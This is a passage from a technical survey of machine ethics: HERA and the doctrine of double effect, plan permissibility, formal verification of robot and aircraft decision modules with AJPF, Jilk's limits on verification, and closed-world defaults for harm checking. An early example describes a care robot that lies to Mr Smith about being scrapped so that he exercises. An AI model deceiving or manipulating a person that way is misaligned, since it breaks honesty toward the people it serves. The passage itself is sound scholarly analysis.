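2. The agent intends nothing bad, so the utility of every intended consequence is at least 0.
3. The agent intends something good, so at least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
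4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than 0.

Throwing the switch passes. The act is neutral, and the bystander intends only that the five survive, which is worth 5. The one death is worth −1, so the total is 4, and the death doesn't cause the five to survive.

In one example that fails condition 4, a care robot wants the unmotivated Mr Smith to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it can't motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. His health has a value of 5 and his false belief −1, so the total is positive. But if we change the model so that he doesn't hold the false belief, he no longer exercises. The false belief is therefore a bad means to a good end, which condition 4 forbids.

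HERA permits the crew to throw the big man into the sea. Lindner and colleagues explain this by noting that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, but HERA would permit it even if it were. In the equations, the others survive because he leaves the boat, whether or not he dies, so his death would be a side effect. Their survival is worth 3 and his death −1, so the total would still be positive.

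### Judging a whole plan

A robot usually carries out a sequence of actions, and judging them one at a time can be a mistake. A utilitarian robot that did so would reject every step that temporarily made things worse, even if it led to a much better result later. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues therefore define ethical principles for whole plans. To find out what would have happened without an action, their method replaces it with an empty one and runs through the rest of the plan, skipping any step that is no longer possible. Events outside the robot's control, such as the trolley's advance, still happen at their set times.

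They define six principles:

- **Deontological:** no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarian:** no reachable final state has a higher total utility than the one the plan leads to.
- **Do no harm:** every harm in the final state would still be there if the robot left out any selection of its actions.
- **Asimovian:** no other plan would avoid any of the harms in the final state.
- **Do no instrumental harm:** no harm in the final state is a means to the robot's goal.
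- **Double effect:** the plan passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has positive utility.

Suppose a plan has a single step, pulling a lever that diverts the trolley from five people to one, and its goal is that the five survive. The five people's survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5, and the one person's survival is worth 1 and that person's death −1. The total is 5 − 1 = 4 with the plan and 1 − 5 = −4 without it, so the plan is permissible for a utilitarian.

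Pulling the lever is also permissible under the deontological principle, because it isn't bad in itself. But it violates "do no harm", because the one person would live if the robot didn't pull the lever. Under the Asimovian principle, pulling it is impermissible for the same reason, but so is doing nothing, since pulling the lever would save the five.

To check the plan against "do no instrumental harm", we delete the one death from the effects and keep everything else. The five still survive, so the death isn't a means and the plan passes. It also passes the principle of double effect, because the goal is good and the good effects outweigh the bad.

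In the footbridge version of the dilemma, the robot can stop the trolley only by pushing a big man off a bridge onto the track. Lindner and colleagues treat pushing as bad in itself, with a utility of −1. Applying the definitions to both plans and to doing nothing gives these verdicts:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
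| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Do no harm | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Do no instrumental harm | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

The do-no-harm test has to cover every combination of actions that could be left out of a plan, because leaving out only single actions, or only the whole plan, can miss a harm. If one robot gives Anna two fatal doses, she dies if it leaves out just one of them, but lives if it leaves out both. (The test still misses the harm when a second robot gives the other dose, because that dose isn't part of the plan.) If a robot puts out a house fire and then lights it again, the house burns with or without the plan, but is safe if the robot leaves out only the second step.

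A plan with 20 actions has about a million combinations to check, and a plan with 50 has over a quadrillion. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for "do no harm", "do no instrumental harm" or double effect is co-NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule out violations quickly.

Checking the utilitarian and Asimovian principles is PSPACE-complete because the program has to consider every plan the robot could have chosen instead. Computer scientists believe this is harder still. Only the deontological check is always fast, since it looks at each action once. These results describe the worst case, and a plan with five steps has only 32 possible selections of steps.

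### Proofs about two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a theorem prover instead of flipping variables. They work in the deontic cognitive event calculus, which they later proposed for guns. An action complies with their version of the doctrine if:

- the premises don't prove that the action is forbidden
- they prove that its net utility, up to some chosen time, is above a threshold
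- they prove that the agent intends at least one good effect
- they don't prove that the agent intends any bad effect
- they prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one

The paper leaves a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, for future work. Two of the listed conditions require only that a proof is missing. An agent with harmful intentions therefore meets the fourth condition if nobody has recorded those intentions.

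Verifying that an agent complies with the doctrine of double effect requires access to its intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, and nobody can verify this from inputs and outputs alone. Utilities can't substitute for intentions, because winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few of them intend to win it.

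Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use an unusual test for whether one effect is a means to another. They delete every premise that mentions any person or thing involved in the first effect. If the second effect then doesn't occur, the first was a means to it. For example, if someone throws a stone at a window, deleting the stone leaves the window intact. The test is less convincing when someone hits the window with a bat, because it deletes the window as well. They call the definition "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt.

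In both test cases, a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley. Each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5. The premises include an obligation to save the two people, from which the prover derives that the agent intends to save them.

The cases differ only in the condition about means. If we delete the third person from the first case, the switch still saves the two, so the third person's death is a side effect. In the second case, nobody is then left to stop the trolley and the two die, so the third person's death is a means of saving them. The prover took 0.49 seconds to show that switching meets this condition and 0.055 seconds to show that pushing doesn't.

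These times are encouraging, but each case had fewer than 40 premises, and the researchers wrote them all by hand, including the obligation. The formalization also can't handle uncertainty, so it can't represent a push that will probably stop the trolley.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a simpler test for planning programs. A harm is a means to a benefit if some action requires the harm and a later action produces the benefit. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions in a plan can serve different parts of the goal. Suppose a robot wakes a patient, gives him his medicine and then waters the plants. He must be awake to take the medicine, so under the simpler test, his lost sleep is a means to watering the plants.

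### People as means and as ends

HERA also has a test based on Kant's rule that you should never treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. The models for this test record which people each action or consequence affects, and whether it affects them positively or negatively. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, an action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them. There are two definitions of treating someone as a means:

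- **Narrow:** the person is affected by something that helps to bring about the goal.
- **Broad:** the person is affected by anything that the action causes.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. In the trolley dilemma, the person on the side track is not a means in the narrow sense, because their death doesn't help save the five. They are a means in the broad sense, and because the goal doesn't benefit them, throwing the switch is impermissible under that definition. The paper leaves the choice between the definitions to whoever builds the model.

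This test permits some actions that double effect forbids, such as amputating Bob's leg so that he survives. Double effect forbids the amputation because it is a bad means to a good end, but this test permits it because the goal benefits Bob, so he is an end as well as a means.

It also forbids some actions that harm nobody. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. He is using Alice to please Celia, so the action is impermissible unless Alice's happiness is also one of his goals. By the same logic, anyone who takes a taxi must have the driver's income as one of their goals. That seems too demanding, since paying the fare should be enough.

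*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the principles disagree. A smart home can keep a child quiet by turning on a video game, which is bad for the child. It can also remind the mother to wrap her Christmas presents, but she would rather watch her favourite television show. A utilitarian house turns on the game but does not remind the mother. A Kantian house turns on the game and also reminds her, because the child benefits from the presents. A house that follows double effect does neither, because both options use something bad to achieve something good.

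### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher's smart home also follows double effect, with much more at stake. It runs on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. Its simplified model has two actions, turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, and the following equations:

- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on or daylight
- people_leave := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
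- people_safe := people_leave or not danger

As before, "lights_on" is worth −1 and "people_safe" 10. No other utilities are listed, so we can treat them as 0. If there is a fire at night, "danger" is true and "daylight" is false. The house can take either action, both or neither:

| Option | Are people safe? | Total utility | Why double effect forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0 | The total isn't positive |
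| Lights only | no | −1 | The total isn't positive |
| Evacuation only | no | 0 | The total isn't positive |
| Both | yes | 9 | A bad consequence is a means to a good one |

The last row contains the mistake. To test whether the lights are a means to safety, we make "lights_on" false and recompute. People then can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. The lights are therefore a but-for cause of their safety. Since the lights have negative utility and safety has positive utility, the rescue violates condition 4.

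The rescue would still be impermissible even if the electricity counted as −0.001 and safety as a million, because the program compares harms with benefits only in condition 5, which the rescue easily satisfies.

The published model has other problems. The house is supposed to intend that the lights are on, which has a utility of −1, so turning them on also violates condition 2. The evacuation is supposed to make people leave, but leaving has no listed utility. Unless someone gives it a positive one, the house doesn't intend anything good, and condition 3 would block an evacuation even in daylight.

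Two of the formulas are also too strict. HERA's condition 4 forbids a bad means to a good effect, but Dennis and Fisher's formula also forbids a bad means to a neutral effect. Being able to see is neutral in this model, so whether or not there is a fire, the house could never turn on the lights to help people see at night.

In condition 2, Dennis and Fisher's wording requires the utility of intended consequences to be at least 0, but their formula requires it to be greater than 0. Both the HERA paper and the poster about the Christmas presents, which Bentzen co-wrote, use "at least 0". This also better fits the doctrine, which forbids intending harm but not intending something neutral. The formula is probably a slip, but a program that followed it would reject any action with a neutral intended consequence.

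### Repairing the smart home

In this model, Dennis and Fisher's repair gives the electricity an equation of its own:

- electricity_used := lights_on

The −1 moves from "lights_on" to "electricity_used". If we make "electricity_used" false, the lights stay on and everyone gets out, so using electricity is a side effect. The total is still 9, and the rescue now meets condition 4. It also meets condition 2 if neutral intentions are allowed, because having the lights on is now neutral. To meet condition 3, we still have to specify in the model that the house intends people to be safe.

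Dennis and Fisher don't explain why the builders disagreed about the repair. One reason to hesitate is that the same move could excuse pushing the man off the footbridge. In the planning model, "dead on the track" is a single fact, so deleting the man's death also removes his body from the track, and the trolley kills the five. Suppose we split this fact in two, as the repair does with the lights:

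- man_on_track := push
- man_dies := man_on_track
- trolley_stops := man_on_track

We can now remove the man's death while leaving him on the track. The trolley still stops, so his death is only a side effect. Pushing him then violates the doctrine of double effect only if someone has declared pushing bad in itself.

Both repairs describe the world correctly. Light would help people escape even if it used no electricity, and the man's body would stop the trolley even if he survived. It is unclear how closely a harm must be tied to a means to count as part of that means, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

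This trick doesn't work on Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, because the test removes the man and not just his death. But the test may block the rescue even after the repair. If the model describes the bad effect as the lamps using electricity, the test deletes every premise about the lamps, including the ones that let people see the way out.

Another option is to let condition 4 ignore very small harms. This would permit saving the people in the house, but someone would have to decide which harms are small enough to ignore, and whether that limit should rise with the number of lives at stake. If it rises far enough, a single death falls under the limit, and the doctrine no longer forbids killing the man on the bridge.

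The house could instead follow a Pareto principle, which *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016) recommends for most civilian robots. For disasters in which many lives may be at stake, the paper recommends less strict principles, such as double effect. HERA's Pareto principle permits an option unless another is better in some respect and worse in none. It would permit the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but it would also permit the house to do nothing, because doing nothing saves electricity.

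A utilitarian house would have to carry out the rescue because it has the highest total utility. The Kantian test would permit it in the original model, as long as the goal is the occupants' safety and nobody else pays for the electricity. The occupants pay a little for the lights, but they are also the people the rescue benefits. This seems to explain why the rescue is acceptable better than the fact that electricity use comes after the lights in the causal chain.

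## Checking every decision an agent can make

The verdicts on the smart home all concern one night with a fire. The people who live there also need to know what it does during the day, or when someone burns toast. Engineers can try to prove a property of the program that makes the decisions, such as "whenever the program believes that there is a fire, it starts an evacuation", instead of judging each case separately. Such a proof covers every choice the program can make, including those in situations nobody thought of.

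### Every combination of beliefs

Most of these proofs concern belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A belief is a stored statement, such as "there is an obstacle", which other software derives from sensor data. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is pursuing now. The agent's program is a set of rules for what to do given its beliefs and goals.

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of 2023 slides, Dennis explains the method with a vehicle that has two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. Each belief can be present or absent, so there are four combinations. The model checker runs the agent on all four and confirms that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The combination with both beliefs matters most, because both rules then apply.

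A real agent receives new information many times during a run. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues explain in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) that the model checker follows a run until it ends or reaches a state the checker has already examined. The checker then goes back to the last input, supplies a different one and continues from there, until it has tried every possible input.

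The checker tries every input, so the proof needs no assumptions about how the world behaves. But the inputs are the agent's beliefs, which may be false if a sensor is broken. Fisher writes in his workshop slides that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

The three systems below all use AJPF, a model checker for agent programs.

### A robot that simulates its options

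Alan Winfield and colleagues built a small robot with a "consequence engine". Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action and scores the outcome for the robot and any nearby human. For example, being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot can choose any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it must choose an action with the least bad outcome for the human. It may therefore bump into someone to stop them from walking into a hole.

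In the physical tests, other small robots stood in for the humans. With one "human", the robot prevented the fall every time. With two, it rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that AJPF could check it. Their version has a list of who takes priority, with humans above robots, and works like this:

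1. Simulate each action and list its outcomes.
2. For each action, add up the scores of everything that would happen to humans, and keep only the actions with the lowest total.
3. Do the same for robots with the actions that are left.

From the remaining actions, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Dennis and colleagues first checked the robot in a toy world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot can move to any square in one step, and each of two humans has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. Using AJPF, they proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human, and the robot moves only in straight lines. They therefore proved a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has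 a safe path to them, the human doesn't fall in.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. One human never falls into the hole, but the other does with a probability of 0.71875. At the start, the robot can't detect that anyone is in danger, so it heads for the far corner, which is the closest it can safely get to its goal. From there, the hole blocks its way to the second human. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it can't predict that the corner will be a bad position for a rescue. The weaker property still holds in all these runs because the robot had no safe path when the danger arose.

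These probabilities differ a lot from the physical test results. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the grid, which is much cruder than the real arena.

They also checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. This makes 16 possible combinations per action and 65,536 for all four actions. They used AJPF to prove that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole, it predicts the same for all the other actions. If it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, then every alternative puts the robot or a human in the hole, or involves a human in a collision. The paper gives no state counts or running times.

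This check assumes that each outcome occurs at most once per action, so it doesn't cover cases where several people suffer the same harm. With Winfield's scores, three people in collisions add up to 12, while one person in the hole counts as 10. The engine would then let one person fall into the hole to keep three others from colliding, although the proof seems to show that it treats falls as worse than collisions.

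The proof also covers only the rewritten engine, not the Python program that Winfield's robot ran. That program combined distances and dangers into a single weighted score, and nobody proved that the two programs make the same choices. Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, object that the approach is too narrow because it considers ethics only when the agent uses this one procedure to choose between actions.

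### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

Bremner and colleagues linked the proof more closely to the robot's own code by writing its decision module in a restricted style of Python, which another program automatically translates into a form that AJPF can check. They chose Asimov's laws as the rules because the laws are simple and well known, without claiming that robots should follow them.

In the experiments, two humanoid robots walk across an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with a safe object and a dangerous one on the far side. One robot plays the human. The other has an "ethical layer", which does the following about once a second:

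1. It simulates the tasks that the robot's ordinary controller suggests, such as walking to one of the objects.
2. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, it adds three new ones, each of which is to walk to a point on the human's path.
3. It compares all the tasks and picks the best.
4. It records its beliefs and reasons in a log, so that people can later find out why it acted as it did.

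The module compares two tasks first by how far each would leave the human from danger. If they tie, it compares how close each would bring the robot to the place a human has ordered it to go, and then how far each would leave the robot from danger. It breaks any remaining ties on practical matters, such as how far the robot has to walk. Two distances count as equal if both are good enough. In most of the experiments, two tasks counted as equally safe for the human if both would leave the human more than 1.5 metres from danger.

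The robot behaved as the laws require. It avoided the dangerous object when it had no orders and walked to it when ordered. When the human was heading for danger, the robot ignored its order until it had blocked the human's path, and then obeyed.

For the proof, the researchers replaced distances with the results of comparisons. For any two tasks and each of the three laws, AJPF tries out three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie. The researchers describe the properties they proved roughly as follows:

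- **First Law:** no other task would have been safer for the human than the chosen one.
- **Second Law:** if another task would have carried out the order better, it would have been more dangerous for the human.
- **Third Law:** if another task would have been safer for the robot, it would have been worse for the human or for the order.

AJPF needed less than a minute per property for two tasks, but about three days for three:

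| Property | Two tasks (1,192 states) | Three tasks (1,708,076 states) |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second Law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third Law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

With three possible results for each of three laws, one pair of tasks has 27 combinations of results. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 27 × 27 × 27, or almost 20,000 combinations, even without counting the rules for ties.

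The results for three tasks also depend on an extra assumption. The researchers first ran AJPF on all combinations, and gave up after a week. Many of these combinations are impossible, such as task 1 being better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. In such a circle no task is best, so the module doesn't choose any. This is why AJPF quickly found a counterexample when the researchers used it to try to prove that the robot always chooses a task.

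Proving that the robot always chooses a task matters because the three properties concern only the task it has chosen, so a robot that never chooses one satisfies all of them. After the researchers excluded circular comparisons, AJPF completed this proof in about three days. The assumption is reasonable, since comparisons of distance can't be circular, and Bremner and colleagues suggest that a monitor could check such assumptions while the robot is running.

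The argument for checking only three tasks is that the ethical layer adds three when a human is in danger. But in the rescue experiments, the robot compared five, because the two original tasks stayed on the list. The rules always compare two tasks at a time, so they probably work just as well for five, but AJPF did not check this.

The printed formulas don't quite match the descriptions either. The formula for the First Law has the two tasks the wrong way round, and the one for the Third Law swaps the human's danger with the robot's. These are probably misprints, because AJPF could not have proved both of the first two formulas, as printed, for the same robot. But the printed third formula would be trivially true of this robot, because it applies only when another task is safer for the human, which never happens. If someone had entered it into AJPF, it would have passed without testing the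 Third Law.

The proof doesn't cover the thresholds, because AJPF receives the results of the comparisons, not the distances. If someone changed 1.5 metres to one centimetre, the robot would let people walk right up to the danger, and the proof would still be valid. It also doesn't cover the simulation, which assumes that people walk in a straight line towards an object, don't know which objects are dangerous, and stop when the robot is within half a metre. Someone who steps around the robot could get hurt even if the robot has obeyed all three laws according to its beliefs.

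### An aircraft that runs out of fuel

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied an uncrewed aircraft that may have only bad options. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013) describes the design in detail.

In normal flight, the agent uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots. The researchers assume that these plans are ethical. If none applies, or the agent has tried them without success, it requests new ones from a separate planning program. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it may violate, and the agent picks the most ethical plan.

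The general policy ranks four kinds of harm. Harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. For each phase of a flight, the designers turn this into a list of specific concerns, each with a number, where a higher number is worse. The agent then compares two plans as follows:

1. It finds the worst concern that each plan violates. If one of them has a lower number, that plan is better.
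2. If the numbers are equal, the plan that violates fewer concerns with this number is better.
3. If there is still a tie, it repeats the comparison with the next number down.

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner returns three options:

| Landing site | Concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
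| Field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rules out the field with people because its worst concern is rated 5, while the worst concern for each of the other options is rated 4. The field with power lines and the road each violate one concern rated 4, so the agent compares the concerns rated 3. The field with power lines violates one of these and the road violates none, so the aircraft lands on the road.

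This seems right, but the method is coarse. It records only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how severe or likely the violation is. Landing in a field with one walker at the far end counts the same as landing in a field with a music festival, and avoiding damage to infrastructure, however great, could never justify even a tiny risk to the walker. The numbers in the landing example also depart from the general policy, under which damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property, because they give damage to the aircraft the lowest number.

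The published running times come from another scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a turn to the right, but the intruder continues to approach. The planner then suggests turning left, making an emergency landing or returning to base. AJPF examined every order in which the agent might try these plans, with each plan either succeeding or failing. The search covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property. The properties require that the agent pick a plan that violates some concern only if every other plan it hasn't tried violates one at least as serious.

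These properties alone would allow the aircraft to land among the power lines, because the worst concern there is as bad as the worst one on the road. The researchers write that similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

In her slides, Dennis describes two more ways to check the aircraft. One uses unnamed plans and tries every combination of violated concerns. The other fixes the landing sites and their consequences but varies which sites are available, and confirms that the aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available.

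### Why the proof is about the least bad option

The more desirable property, that the aircraft never endangers anything, is false because all three landing sites violate some concern and the aircraft can't stay in the air without fuel. A model checker would return this case as a counterexample. To make the property true, the designers would have to ensure that a harmless option always exists.

Formal verification can ensure that an agent chooses the best option available. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the proved property is that the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only when all its other options are worse. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts this with systems that judge each choice as simply ethical or unethical. Such a system can't help a pilot who has only unethical choices left.

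However, a plan is "available" only if it is on the planner's list. If the list omits landing in an empty meadow next to the road, the aircraft lands on the road, and the property still holds. The 2013 study used a fixed list of plans for each scenario instead of a real planner. The labels may also be wrong, for example if the planner has no information about people in a field. The 2016 paper therefore claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

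The ranking can be wrong too. In a third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of airport staff, or carry on towards a crewed aircraft crossing ahead. The text of the 2013 paper ranks a collision with the crewed aircraft as worst (4) and damage to the agent's own aircraft as least bad (1). The agent turns left.

But the program printed next to the text reverses these numbers, giving damage to the aircraft itself a 4 and hitting the crewed aircraft a 1. If the agent used these numbers and still treated higher ones as worse, it would drive straight into the crewed aircraft. This would be the least bad option according to its ranking, so the proof would succeed. The reversal is probably a slip in the printed program, since the agent reportedly turned left. Checking a more specific property, such as "the aircraft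 never carries on towards a crewed aircraft if it can turn left into the lights", would expose such a mistake. Dennis recommends adding such properties as sanity checks, along with tests of specific scenarios where people agree on the right choice.

### Why no program can check every agent

The researchers had to rewrite, translate or extend each of these three agents before AJPF could check it. Jilk (2016) proves in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that no program can determine, for every agent and every set of rules, whether the agent always obeys them. Such a program would make checking agents much easier.

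Jilk describes an agent as a program that repeatedly receives an input and responds with an action. A set of rules divides all possible histories of inputs and actions into good and bad ones. He assumes that the rules are non-trivial, meaning that some histories are good and some are bad, and viable, meaning that an agent that has behaved well so far always has a good action available.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with a robot that has a program hidden inside it:

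1. Take any computer program P.
2. Build a robot that obeys all the rules and runs one step of P between actions.
3. If P ever finishes, the robot breaks a rule.
4. The robot therefore always obeys the rules if and only if P runs forever.
5. So if we could check every robot, we could also find out for every program whether it runs forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no procedure can check every robot.

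Jilk himself uses Rice's theorem, a more general result from 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine for every program whether it has such a property. Jilk then only has to show that some agents always obey the rules and some don't. Obedient agents exist because a good action is always available, and disobedient ones exist because some histories are bad.

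If the aircraft's rules forbid all harm, they are not viable in Jilk's sense, because sometimes landing at any site would break one of them. Jilk leaves such cases aside, but the hidden program argument also works there if the robot chooses the least bad option until P finishes and a worse one afterwards.

Some agents can be verified despite the theorem. For example, an agent that never acts never does anything forbidden. But each agent needs its own proof, and a new one whenever its program changes. Jilk thinks this would be a heavy burden for an artificial general intelligence, whose developers would revise it constantly. If the agent also learns, the proof has to cover everything it might learn from.

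Theorem provers face a similar limit. Mermet and Simon prefer them to model checkers because the number of possible runs grows so quickly. They turn ranked moral rules into ordinary statements about the agent. Suppose an agent controls the traffic light on a main road. One rule forbids it to show green while the light on the side road is green or orange, and a lower-ranked rule requires it always to show green. Together, the two rules become:

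- If the side road's light is green or orange, the main road's light is orange or red.
- Otherwise, the main road's light is green.

A prover can then try to show that the agent's program satisfies both statements. But first-order logic is only semi-decidable, so a complete search will eventually find a proof if a statement follows from the premises, but may never end if it doesn't. So when a prover has found nothing after an hour, the engineers can't tell whether the agent breaks the rule or the proof is hard to find.

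### Small models and separate checkers

One way around Jilk's theorem is to check a finite model, because the proof with the hidden program requires unlimited memory. An agent with a fixed number of states must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a checker that examines every state is certain to finish. This is why AJPF could give a definite answer about the aircraft's 54 states.

Real computers also have finite memory, but it can be in far too many states to check them all. The computer that checked the Asimov robot had 8 GB, which can be in more than 2 to the power of 60 billion states. Engineers therefore have to leave almost everything out of the model, as Bremner and colleagues did when they replaced distances with "better", "worse" and "tied". The proof then depends on the premise that nothing they left out affects the decision. Dyoub and Lisi's 2025 check of the care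 robot was also feasible because the model had only twelve rules.

Jilk's alternative is a separate program that he calls a deontological governor. It receives the history so far and the agent's proposed action. If the action complies with the rules, the governor allows it, and otherwise it substitutes one that does. Engineers can verify this small program once and leave the agent unverified. The agent can learn, or its developers can rewrite it, without a new proof.

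This is much more practical than verifying a whole agent, but it only works if a program can decide whether any given action complies with the rules. For some sensible rules, no program can. Suppose an agent may build other agents, but only ones that always behave well. To apply this rule, the governor would have to solve the problem that Jilk proved unsolvable. The designers could instead require every new agent to have the same governor, but then each new agent must also have the same kinds of inputs and actions as its builder. The rules must also forbid the agent from tampering with the governor, and someone has to revise them whenever the agent gets a new sensor or a new arm.

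Jilk's other objection applies to the three systems above, which all verify a decision module inside a larger machine. He imagines a module whose only outputs are "I will do something good" and "I will do something bad". It is easy to build one that always gives the first output, and to prove that it does. But this proof is worthless, because the rest of the machine determines what happens. Jilk grants that real decision modules are better than this, but he thinks they too leave out the hard part, which is how perceptions become beliefs and decisions become movements.

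This criticism is correct, and the researchers largely agree with it. Bremner and colleagues write that it is possible to show that an agent acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world. Such a proof is still useful for an aircraft, because it rules out mistakes in the decision program and lets engineers focus their tests on the sensors and the planner. Jilk accepts that the approach can help in narrow, regulated domains.

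He is more worried about machines that can act anywhere. Suppose such a machine has the rule "never kill a human", and its designers define killing with a list of weapons and poisons. No such list can be complete, so a machine that gains something from a person's death could find a method that isn't on it. If the designers instead forbid the machine to cause a death, they need a definition of "cause" that covers every method, and the machine needs enough knowledge to recognise when the definition applies.

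## When knowledge is incomplete

The proof about the generator in the closed garage had every premise it needed because someone wrote the premises for that proof. Suppose the subclass rule that every petrol engine is a combustion engine (line 7) is missing.

The prover can still derive that the generator is a petrol engine. But the rule about carbon monoxide applies only to combustion engines, and the prover can no longer show that the generator is one. It therefore cannot prove that running the generator emits the gas, that the gas may poison someone, or that the chatbot's answer is harmful, even though the real generator still fills the garage with carbon monoxide.

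There is no proof that the answer is harmless either. The remaining ten premises are consistent with both the real world and a world where petrol engines emit nothing. These premises can't prove any answer harmless, not even one that recommends a torch, because their rules about harm all have the form "if these conditions hold, the action may cause death". Proving that an action can't cause death would require an "only if" rule, such as "an action may cause death only if it emits a poison, starts a fire, ...". That rule is true only if it lists every way an action may cause death, and nobody has such a list.

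Failing to prove that an act is harmful does not prove that it is harmless, so a system needs some way to handle acts for which it can prove neither.

### Closed and open worlds

Under the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter named in 1978, a system treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. Without line 7, it concludes that the generator isn't a combustion engine, that running the generator can't cause death, and that the answer isn't harmful. Under the open-world assumption, the system treats a statement as unknown if it can neither prove nor refute it, so it draws no conclusion about whether the answer is harmful.

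First-order provers use the open-world assumption. Prolog, the language Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote their pandemic rules in, uses a version of the closed-world assumption, because "not p" succeeds when the search for a proof of p fails.

The closed-world assumption works well for complete records. If morphine isn't on a patient's list of prescriptions, a nurse can conclude that nobody has prescribed it. The assumption works badly for allergies, because a blank entry may mean either that the patient has none or that nobody asked.

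Treating every unproven statement as false can also produce contradictions. Suppose a nurse records that Anna is allergic to penicillin or aspirin, because Anna can't remember which. The system can't prove either allergy, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the nurse's record.

The closed-world assumption can make a system careless or careful, depending partly on the choice of predicates. In the generator example, the rule about poisoning requires ClosedRoom(garage). If nobody has recorded this, the system assumes that the garage is open and permits the advice. An engineer could instead write almost the same rule for rooms that are *not* ventilated. If nobody has recorded any ventilation, the system then assumes that there is none and withholds the advice, even if the garage is ventilated.

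### The price of each default

An open-world system still has to release or withhold an answer when the prover reaches no verdict on it. Suppose a chatbot drafts a million answers a day, the prover reaches no verdict on 1 per cent of them, and 1 in 1,000 of those 10,000 is dangerous. If the system permits whatever it can't prove harmful, it releases 10 dangerous answers a day. If it forbids whatever it can't prove harmless, it withholds those 10 along with 9,990 harmless ones. The share without a verdict would probably be much larger than 1 per cent, because harmlessness is so hard to prove.

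Jilk describes the same choice for rules about behaviour. A permissive approach allows whatever is desirable or neutral, and a restrictive one allows only what is unambiguously desirable. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) draws on robotics, where engineers often know the set of safe states only approximately. If their approximation lies inside the true set, a robot that stays within it is safe but cannot take some harmless actions. If the approximation extends beyond the true set, the robot may do something dangerous while appearing to comply.

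Forbidding more actions can make a system less safe. If someone asks how to help a choking child and the system withholds a correct answer, the child could die. A designer therefore needs to know what happens when the system does nothing as well as when it acts.

### The frame problem

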